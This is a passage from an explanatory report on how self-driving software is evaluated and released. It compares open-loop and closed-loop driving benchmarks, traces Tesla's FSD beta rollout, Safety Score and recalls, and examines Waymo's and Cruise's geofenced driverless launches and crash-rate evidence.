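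The starting scene can also be a problem. If the customer was tailgating, the simulation starts the software half a second behind another car, even though it might never have followed that closely. It may then crash through no fault of its own. Li and colleagues warn more generally that testing a vehicle in scenarios it cannot possibly handle leads to unjustified rejections. Because they found most autopilots to be inconsistent, a developer should also simulate each disagreement from many slightly different starting points.

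### Early tests of open-loop scores

Developers would not need to simulate everything if they could show that scores on recordings predict how well software drives. Codevilla and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2018. They trained 45 models to imitate an automated expert in CARLA, a driving simulator, using between 12 minutes and 80 hours of data. They measured how much each model's steering differed from the expert's on recorded drives, then had each model attempt 25 trips.

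In a town and weather that were not in the models' training data, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two of the models had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. When Codevilla and colleagues used the error to choose between versions of a model, they picked the version that drove best in only 6 of 12 cases.

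Better formulas for the error raised the correlation to 0.65 at most. Adding recordings from two side cameras, pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, raised it to 0.77. A side view resembles what the front camera would record if the car had strayed from its path, so the test covered some situations where the software has to recover.

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found an even worse mismatch using nuPlan, which has 1,300 hours of real driving data and a simulator. They gave two scores out of 100 to each of several planners, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. The open-loop score measured how closely a planner predicted the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score measured progress, collisions and rule-keeping while the planner drove for 15 seconds among simulated cars that reacted to it.

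| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Follows the middle of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | Extends the car's current motion along the lane, with no information about other road users | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Drives like PDM-Closed, but corrects its predictions more than two seconds ahead | 84 | 92 |

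The planner with the highest open-loop score had no information about other cars. The simulator's steering control uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so PDM-Hybrid and PDM-Closed, the planners in the last two rows, drive identically. Dauner and colleagues doubled the open-loop score by changing predictions beyond those two seconds, which had no effect on how the car drove.

IDM's score can't be explained mainly by the other simulated cars following the same rule, a possibility that *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the nuPlan benchmark, raises. IDM scored almost the same, 76, when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. The simulator does have flaws, though. Even the human driver's own recorded path scored only 80 among reacting cars, compared with 94 among replayed ones, because a human's decisions, too, fit only the traffic in which they were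 made.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied nuScenes, then a common test for software that plans a path directly from camera images. They built a small model that received only the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and an instruction such as "turn left". Its predictions were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading system with cameras. When the researchers replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, its error rose only to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect anything. Halving the speed reported to VAD raised its error to 3.19 metres.

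The blind model did well partly because 73.9% of the data consisted of driving straight ahead. The car's speed and direction also gave it information about what a competent human driver had already seen and decided. That information is lost once a blind model drives the car itself.

### The best current methods

These results led researchers to stop measuring distance from the driver's path and to ask what would happen if the car followed the software's plan. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates this for four seconds while the other cars replay their recorded movements. The score drops to zero for serious violations, such as leaving the drivable area or causing a collision with a moving car, and otherwise rewards progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. This score matched closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. But the software plans only once and can't respond to what happens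 next, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, also tested whether the software could recover after departing from the human driver's path. Before the test, they used recordings to generate artificial camera images from positions up to two metres to either side of that path, and from further ahead or behind. The software first plans four seconds of driving from the real images. It then plans again from the artificial ones, and the images closest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most towards the second-stage score. The final score multiplies the results of the two stages, so good driving in the first cannot make up for a crash in the second.

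Across 83 planners, this score correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage method. It needed about a sixth as many runs of the planner as a full simulation. The experiments also showed that one system did much worse away from the driver's path. Trained on real images, it scored 61.0 on artificial images from the driver's own position and 44.2 on those from nearby positions. It recognised roads and vehicles almost equally well in both, so image quality probably does not explain the drop.

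A correlation of 0.89 is high, and means the score accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results. But the planners ranged from simple ones that hold a constant speed or acceleration to the best in the field. A company usually has to compare two consecutive versions of its own software, which differ far less. A score that separates good planners from terrible ones may not show which version is slightly more dangerous. Cao and colleagues also say they have not shown a correlation with driving on real roads. Their score ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one, which they acknowledge could hide important failures.

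*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Distance from the human path predicted almost nothing about how well a system did on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM's overall score ranked the systems in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but there were only eight systems, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.5.

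In their breakdown of the score, the part that counts collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop result, while the part that measures progress along the route reached 0.83. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came fifth of eight on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its penalties for driving too slowly. The collision correlation was low partly because all eight systems already avoided nearly all collisions on NAVSIM, so their collision scores differed little. Still, a high correlation with a "driving score" may mostly reflect which software gets to its destination.

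Aich and colleagues tested older open-loop measures on longer routes in several simulated towns and found even weaker correlations than earlier studies had. They improved the best of these measures by more than 13% by giving more weight to errors where the model was unsure. They estimated its uncertainty by running it several times with random parts of its network switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. Closed-loop benchmarks are still under scrutiny too, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) discusses pitfalls in Bench2Drive's protocol. The 2026 survey recommends that researchers support any strong claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reacting traffic, which seems a sensible minimum for developers as well.

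### What passive testing measures well

Passive testing is most reliable when the right answer does not depend on what the software does. Tesla's cut-in predictions meet this condition, as do estimates of the distance to a lorry or the colour of a traffic light. Recordings can be used to test the parts of the software that make these estimates. Codevilla and colleagues call this practice extremely fruitful, but note that it works only if the software has separate parts to test. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not produce a distance estimate that engineers could check.

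It also works better over short periods, because what would happen with the software driving has less time to diverge from the recording. *NAVSIM*'s scores matched closed-loop results more closely when the closed-loop drive lasted four seconds instead of 15. Dauner and colleagues recommend judging predictions of the driver's path over about two seconds. It also works better for emergency braking, which rarely acts and so rarely makes events diverge from the recording.

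Shadow mode is also good for measuring how often situations occur. A simulator can estimate how often software fails when a child runs out from between parked cars, but not how many times per million miles a child does so. Developers need both numbers to calculate a crash rate, and a large fleet of customers' cars is a very good source for the second.

Passive results are much more informative when developers report them separately for each kind of situation. Codevilla and colleagues compared three models on 1,816 dashboard-camera videos of real driving, checking how often each correctly predicted whether the driver would accelerate, brake or turn. On straight stretches, all three were right about 90% of the time. In turns, the worst was right 32% of the time and the best 51%. The overall averages, 78% and 83%, hid most of that difference, so regulators reviewing shadow-mode results should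 ask for the figures by manoeuvre.

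## Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta: release by driver score

A developer has to let software drive to see how it handles situations that its own driving creates. Tesla began doing this on city streets in October 2020 with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. The software steered, braked and accelerated while the car's owner watched the road and took over when it made a mistake, a job that other companies give to paid safety monitors. Tesla classed the software as driver assistance, which left the owner responsible for everything the car did.

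### From 2,000 drivers to three million cars

Tesla sent the first version of the beta to a small early-access group on 20 October 2020. The group still had only about 2,000 drivers in September 2021, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. That month, Tesla began letting other owners request the beta by pressing a button on the car's screen, and it admitted those who kept up a high Safety Score, a rating of their driving, for a week. In late 2022 Tesla dropped this condition and opened the beta to all North American buyers. In 2024 it renamed the software FSD (Supervised).

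Most of the figures below come from Tesla's recall filings and from investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The most recent figure comes from Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

| Date | Who could use the software | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Early-access group | About 2,000 drivers |
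| October 2021 | Early-access group and the first drivers with high scores | 11,728 cars |
| January 2022 | More drivers with high scores | 53,822 cars |
| February 2023 | Any North American buyer | 362,758 cars |
| October 2024 | Owners with FSD (Supervised) | 2,410,002 cars equipped |
| October 2025 | Owners with FSD (Supervised) | 2,882,566 cars equipped |
| March 2026 | Owners with FSD (Supervised) | 3,203,754 cars equipped |

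The last three figures include cars whose owners never use the software. Even so, the trial grew about 180-fold in the 17 months to February 2023. Tesla does not appear to have published, at any of these steps, a standard that the software had to meet before more people received it. The Safety Score requirement applied only to drivers.

The new name did not change the driver's task either. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still tells owners that the software does not make the car autonomous and that they must not "become complacent".

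### What went into the Safety Score

Tesla built the score from an estimate of how often a person would crash. It fitted the formula to 6 billion miles of driving by its customers, as Crider (2021), in *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving*, reported. With the coefficients from Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* rounded, the predicted number of collisions per million miles was

*C* = 0.683 × 1.0234^*W* × 1.1273^*B* × 1.0196^*T* × 1.0014^*F* × 1.3180^*D*,

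where

- *W* is the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 kilometres;
- *B* is the percentage of braking that was hard, meaning that the car lost more than 6.7 mph in a second;
- *T* is the percentage of turning that was aggressive, by a similar measure of sideways force;
- *F* is the percentage of following time, at 50 mph or more, that the driver spent less than one second behind the car in front;
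- *D* is 1 if Autopilot switched itself off because the driver had ignored three warnings to pay attention, and otherwise 0.

The score was then 115.4 − 22.5*C*. A driver with no warnings, hard braking or other faults had a *C* of 0.683 and scored 100. Tesla expected most drivers to score at least 80, which corresponds to a *C* of 1.57. By Tesla's estimate, a driver with a score of 80 would crash 2.3 times as often as one with a perfect score.

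Each additional percentage point of hard braking raised the predicted number of collisions by almost 13%. Spending 60% of following time within a second of the car in front raised it by only 9%, and a driver who did nothing else wrong would still have scored 98.6. Many tailgaters probably lost points indirectly, because they get more warnings and brake harder.

The driver score missed some dangerous habits. InsideEVs described a video whose maker drove too fast, ignored red lights and didn't use the turn signal, all without losing points. Tesla later added speeding, late-night driving and driving without a seat belt to the score, according to its *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

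A more serious weakness was that the score measured how well people drove, when their job in the beta would be to supervise the software. Someone can brake gently for a week and still be slow to notice that the car is about to run a red light. Tesla left almost everything that happened on Autopilot out of the score. Only the forced switch-off related to how well a person supervised software, and it counted only against drivers who had ignored repeated warnings.

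Drivers also knew that Tesla was scoring them. In CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), a Tesla owner described trying never to touch the brake, called the result "a serious grandpa style of driving", and looked forward to braking normally again. The owner thought the score was making Tesla drivers safer overall, and it may have done so for a while. But how someone drives during a week of unusual caution is a poor guide to how they will drive months later.

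### Three recalls

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent beta testers a new version, 10.3. By the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings, and some cars were braking for no reason. Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it, and put others back on an older version or switched off their emergency braking. That evening its engineers found the cause, which Tesla described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). When a car woke from a standby mode, its two main chips could fail to communicate properly. The networks that interpret the camera images then ran irregularly, and could misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles so badly that the car braked. Tesla began sending a corrected version on Monday morning and made the recall official on Tuesday.

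This was a bug, and ordinary testers found it. Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to it and knew of no crashes. Elon Musk wrote that such issues were "to be expected with beta software" (Claims Journal, 2021). The staged rollout worked well, since the fault reached at most 11,728 cars and lasted about a day and a half. But at the same rate of reports, a first wave of 1,000 cars would have produced about three, enough to stop the update with less than a tenth of the exposure. Shadow mode is usually good at catching false braking, but it might have missed this case if the silent software had not gone through the same standby and wake-up sequence.

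The next recall, in February 2022, was over a feature Tesla had built in deliberately. Since the first release in October 2020, cars had been able to roll at up to 5.6 mph through junctions where every road has a stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that had to be met, including that the driver had enabled the function, that every road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and that the software had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

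Testers were unlikely to report this as a malfunction, because the car was doing what they had chosen in the settings. Tesla agreed to disable the function in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. By then it had been on the road for 15 months, and Tesla knew of no collisions. Musk said "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), because the car continued only if it had a clear view. But the car relied on its own detection to judge whether the way was clear. A full stop gives both the driver and the software more time to notice a cyclist they missed at first, so the function removed a safeguard in the cases where detection had failed.

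The February 2023 recall covered all 362,758 cars that had the beta or were about to get it. Tesla listed four problems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023): driving through some junctions on a yellow light that had been on for a while, stopping too briefly at stop signs, adjusting speed badly where the limit changed, and going straight on from turn-only lanes. According to Michigan Public (2023), NHTSA had found problems in its own tests and asked for a recall on 25 January. Two weeks later, Tesla agreed to the recall and promised a software update, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

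Tesla did not say what caused these problems, so it is hard to tell how many were deliberate. The speed problem was at least partly by design, because it depended on an offset from the speed limit that drivers could set. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, the latest from September 2022, and knew of no injuries. The recall applied to every earlier version of the beta, so after more than two years of testing by customers, Tesla had still not corrected behaviour that a regulator considered an unreasonable risk.

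### Why careful testers make software look safe

In supervised driving, a crash usually requires two failures: the software makes a dangerous mistake, and the driver does not correct it in time. The crash rate is roughly

mistakes per mile × share of mistakes the driver fails to correct.

Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. Careful volunteers who fail to correct one mistake in 1,000 will crash once per million miles, while ordinary buyers who fail to correct one in 100 will crash once per 100,000 miles with the same software. A developer who looked only at crashes among the volunteers would underestimate the next stage's crash rate tenfold.

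This is a clear example of the selection effect, and Tesla's admission rule was almost certain to produce it. Tesla chose people who drove gently and who wanted the software enough to change their driving for a week. When it opened the beta to everyone, it lost both forms of selection. The 2.3-fold difference between scores of 80 and 100 gives some idea of the effect's size, but it refers to manual driving, and the difference in watchfulness could be much larger or smaller.

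The same drivers may also watch less carefully as the software improves. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, has long argued that people are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, because they get bored and react late. If better software makes a tenth as many mistakes but drivers miss ten times the share of them, the crash rate stays the same.

Admitting careful drivers first was still a reasonable way to limit harm, and it probably prevented some crashes. But to learn about safety from that stage, Tesla needed to count the software mistakes that drivers corrected as well as the crashes. It could then have estimated what would happen with less attentive drivers. Tesla may have done this, but it did not publish such a count as it expanded the beta.

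### Faults that came to light through crashes

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to the system that detects poor camera visibility. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog or dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall, and added six more incidents for review (NHTSA, 2026).

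Sun glare is common, so the early testers must have encountered it often. They probably had the good judgement to take over in time, which would have kept the problem out of the crash figures. Tesla also began replacing a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, so the beta's first months provide little evidence of how a car without radar performs in fog. Tesla presumably didn't intend the failure to warn drivers, but it chose to rely only on cameras. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA demanded all material connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

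A separate investigation began in October 2025, prompted by owners' complaints, crash reports and news stories. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most involved running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. In some cases the car stopped at a red light and then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Only a large fleet is likely to reveal a fault tied to a single junction, and people crashed before Tesla corrected this one.

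NHTSA is asking whether drivers had enough time to intervene. A car that pulls away gently from a red light is about nine metres into the junction after three seconds, and a driver who has just relaxed because the car stopped may need most of that time to react. If so, even an attentive driver is a weak safeguard against this fault.

In some incidents, cars went straight on from turn-only lanes, which was also one of the problems in the 2023 recall. NHTSA has not established whether the old fault returned. But Tesla's internal documents often refer to "regressions", a programmers' word for things an update makes worse, and NHTSA has asked the company to define the term. Because updates can cause regressions, there is good reason to put each major version through the early stages again.

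Electrek counts a third federal inquiry, into how Tesla reports crashes. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed any of the three. The third affects the other two because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes Tesla may have missed some as a result.

### People who never agreed to take part

Before using the beta, owners had to acknowledge that they were responsible for supervising it, but nobody asked the people around them for consent. If a Tesla brakes for no reason, the greatest danger is a collision with the car behind, and if it rolls past a stop sign, it may hit a pedestrian.

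Some of the people who have died were outside the Tesla. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported the death of an 82-year-old in Buena Vista, New Jersey. A month later, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described another death in the same state. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged in both cases. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that redactions in the federal records limited what the public could learn about such deaths.

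The software can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, US crash investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Bystanders' lack of consent is not a decisive objection by itself. Pedestrians do not consent to learner drivers either, and they benefit if supervised software prevents more crashes than it causes. But learners have to meet public standards that anyone can look up, while Tesla decided for itself when the beta was ready for more streets, so bystanders had to rely on its judgement. Tesla's case therefore depends heavily on whether driving with supervised software is safer, and on whether anyone else can check.

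### Is supervised driving safer?

Tesla advertises that FSD has "7x fewer" major collisions than the average US driver. In November 2025 it reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles of FSD driving in North America, or one per 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla estimates the US average at one per 699,000 miles.

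A more useful comparison is with people driving Teslas themselves. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online summary of evidence, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as emergency braking. EVWire reported that the reduction in 2025 was 44.7% on highways and 40.3% on local streets.

Tesla also argues that it needs this much driving to find rare events. In January 2026, Musk said safe unsupervised driving would require about 10 billion miles of driving, up from an earlier figure of 6 billion, according to Electrek. By late April the fleet was covering roughly 29 million miles a day. At that pace, a dangerous situation that arises once in 50 million miles would occur about every two days. The 2,000 early testers would have needed more than two years to encounter it once, if each had driven 30 miles a day with the software. Finding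 rare events sooner is a real advantage of a large supervised fleet, but it requires exposing many people to the software.

Some engineers reject the whole approach. In *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, DeKort (2019) argued against letting test software drive on public roads while a person watches, which the article calls "shadow" driving even though the software is in control. DeKort objected to the assumption that the person can react fast enough, and wanted developers to use simulation and a planned set of scenarios instead. Later events have supported the concern about reaction time, but the alternative is less convincing as a complete replacement because engineers cannot simulate situations they have not thought of.

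Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, accepts that a sound analysis might show a benefit but thinks Tesla has not produced such an analysis. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he points out that the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. When FSD is compared with manually driven Teslas that have those features, its highway advantage in Tesla's 2025 data shrinks from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

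Koopman also argues that even this comparison may be unfair, because owners choose when to use the software. Suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with 0.1 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 1 on hard roads. Owners use FSD for 80 million easy miles and 20 million hard ones, and drive 20 million easy miles and 80 million hard ones themselves. FSD will have 28 crashes and the human drivers 82, so FSD will look almost three times as safe even though it has prevented no crashes.

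Tesla replies that cars from the same fleet, sending data through the same systems, offer "the most direct and statistically valid comparison". This answers the complaint about old cars and weakens another of Koopman's objections, that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, since that should affect both groups. Separating the figures by type of road also helps account for where owners choose to use FSD, but on any given road they may still switch it off in heavy rain or before a difficult merge.

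Which crashes to count is also disputed. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was active in the five seconds before impact, which it says allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the software puts a car in a bad position and the driver takes over and crashes eight seconds later, NHTSA's rule covers the crash but Tesla's FSD statistics do not. A longer window would also include more crashes that were purely the driver's fault, so Tesla could reasonably publish figures for both windows.

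Tesla compares its crash rate with the US average by counting its own crashes mainly by airbag deployment but using a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Two senators noted in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that towing covers many milder crashes and that federal data on airbag deployments exist. Tesla says the towing data are the closest match in severity, but concedes that its assumptions could skew the average in either direction.

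Tesla's European tests avoid some of these problems but are much too small. Its own test fleet drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the software. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as one collision every 264,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's estimate for the average American driver.

Tesla's figures make it unlikely that supervised FSD is several times more dangerous than manual driving in the conditions where owners use it. They don't show that it is safer, because easier miles and more careful drivers could account for a reduction of only 40–45%.

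Those conditions are also changing. Tesla's safety reports show that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead (2026). The 2025 figures imply about 8.9 million miles per major collision on highways and 2.9 million elsewhere. If both rates had stayed the same, the extra non-highway driving alone would have lowered the overall average from 5.1 million miles per major collision to about 4.8 million. A fall of that size would therefore not show that the software had become worse, and the software could improve while the average stayed the same.

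Outsiders cannot settle the matter from federal crash reports, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and Tesla redacts details of its crashes. In its July 2026 request, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate crash rates itself, but it would also need mileage by road type and weather to compare the rates fairly.

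## Waymo and Cruise: two driverless services launched inside geofences

Waymo and Cruise removed the driver, so nobody on board could correct the software's mistakes. Each company limited the danger with geofences, choosing which streets its cars could use, at what speeds and in what weather, and relaxed these limits step by step. Both did so in San Francisco under the same kinds of California permits, and both reported fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. Cruise lost its driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street, and never carried passengers without a driver again.

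### California's permits

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether the company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, first with a safety monitor, then without one, and finally as a commercial product. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

| Permission | Waymo | Cruise |
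|---|---|---|
| Test without a safety monitor (DMV) | October 2018 | October 2020 |
| Carry passengers without a monitor, free of charge (CPUC) | November 2022 | June 2021 |
| Charge for those rides (CPUC) | August 2023 | June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco; August 2023, at all hours across the city |

Cruise began driverless testing two years after Waymo was allowed to, but it started charging passengers 14 months before Waymo did. Its first paid service was limited to 30 cars, which could run only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., on selected streets, at no more than 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog.

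To get these permits, a company mostly certifies its own readiness. The DMV asks for insurance, a remote link to each car, and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews. The CPUC asks for a passenger safety plan. Neither agency set a maximum crash rate, so the evidence that the software drove well enough came from the companies.

### The evidence behind Waymo's steps

Waymo began testing on public roads in 2009 with trained operators at the wheel and made its first fully driverless trip in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In Phoenix, it invited members of the public to ride with a safety monitor from 2017, removed the monitor for some of them in 2019, and opened the driverless service to everyone in October 2020. In San Francisco, employees rode without a monitor from March 2022, invited riders followed once the California Public Utilities Commission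 allowed it, and anyone could ride from June 2024. In each new city, Waymo starts with closed-course trials and then tests on public roads in phases (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo added freeways last, for employees in January 2024 and for the public in November 2025.

Waymo described how it decides on such steps in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Before each step, staff review results from simulation, test tracks and public roads in light of the conditions the cars will face, and approve the step if they find no unreasonable risk. After launch, they check whether the cars still meet the metrics used for the approval. Waymo uses the same method whether a step opens the service to employees, invited riders or the public. Outsiders know what kind of evidence it uses, but they can't judge how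 strict its standard is because Waymo doesn't publish the figures a release has to reach.

The Phoenix results are the best example of that evidence. Over 6.1 million miles, nearly all with an operator at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened each time an operator took over if the operator had not done so, and found another 29 contacts, more than half of the combined total. The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Waymo did not expect any of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Tesla did not publish a count of this kind as it expanded its beta.

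By September 2020, the month before Waymo opened the service to everyone in Phoenix, only 65,000 of those miles had been driverless. Even if none of them had involved a crash, the rule of three would allow a true rate as high as one crash every 22,000 miles, many times the human rate. Waymo's decision to open the service therefore rested on supervised driving and simulation.

A small fleet hardly ever encounters severe crashes, so Waymo reconstructed fatal ones from police reports and put its software in the place of one of the drivers, as Zanardi and colleagues recount. In a follow-up, the software avoided 75% of the crashes in which someone else had made the first mistake, compared with 62.5% for a model of a sober driver who never looked away. This is a sensible way to test for known dangers, but reconstructed human crashes can't contain mistakes that only software would make.

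### How Waymo's record compares with human drivers

After Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, the company could measure their crash rate directly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which compared the cars with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims, as described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The table adds the IIHS study and Waymo's own September 2026 figures, as reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

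| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crash records, corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Similar, also adjusted for where the cars drove | 96% (87–99%) in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 85% (39–99%) in crashes with serious injuries |
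| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against human drivers in the same postal areas | 88% in property-damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| Independent institute | 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 68% in all crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271.3 million | Waymo's human benchmark | 82% in injury crashes |

The latest figure corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Allowing for chance variation in the 185, the reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. That range leaves out uncertainty in the benchmark, which is a more important source of doubt.

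One objection is that Waymo employees wrote the main studies. IIHS is independent, but it also relied on Waymo for the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Its results are consistent with the Waymo studies, though the mix of crash types does not show how often the cars crash.

The IIHS count also depends on judgement. *Rise of the machines* explains that the researchers read each crash description and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203. Mistaken judgements could account for the whole difference only if the researchers had wrongly excluded nearly 140 crashes.

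The average human driver may also be too weak a benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurance study partly addressed this with a second benchmark of recent cars with modern safety features. Against that benchmark, the reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%.

Empty cars bias the injury figures too. Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Suppose that in a two-car crash, each occupied car has a 10% chance of having someone injured. A crash between two occupied cars would then cause an injury 19% of the time, but a crash between an occupied car and an empty one would do so only 10% of the time. If half of Waymo's cars were empty, it would have about 24% fewer injury crashes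 than human drivers even if it crashed just as often. This bias is substantial but much too small to explain an 82% reduction.

The objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the conclusion. Waymo's cars very probably crash much less often than people do on the city streets where most of this driving took place. But a crash rate doesn't count dangerous behaviour that didn't cause a crash, and several of Waymo's recalls have concerned such behaviour.

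### Faults that Waymo found in service

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Within 16 days, Waymo had updated the software and maps in all 672 cars. Waymo does not appear to have recalled these cars over poles again. It found and fixed this fault after one harmless crash, as a limited rollout is meant to allow.

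Collisions with gates and chains took Waymo much longer to address. Its cars hit 16 of these and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem and was working on it, but the key update did not reach the whole fleet until 26 December. The last collision happened while Waymo was installing that update, so it isn't evidence of whether the fix worked.

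Waymo introduced the school-bus fault in a software update in August 2025. Its cars have a function that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in the way, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it first released the new version on 20 August and put it on most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known violation came on 22 September, after this staged rollout had reached most of the fleet. The few cars running the update in the first weeks probably met too few stopped school buses to reveal the problem.

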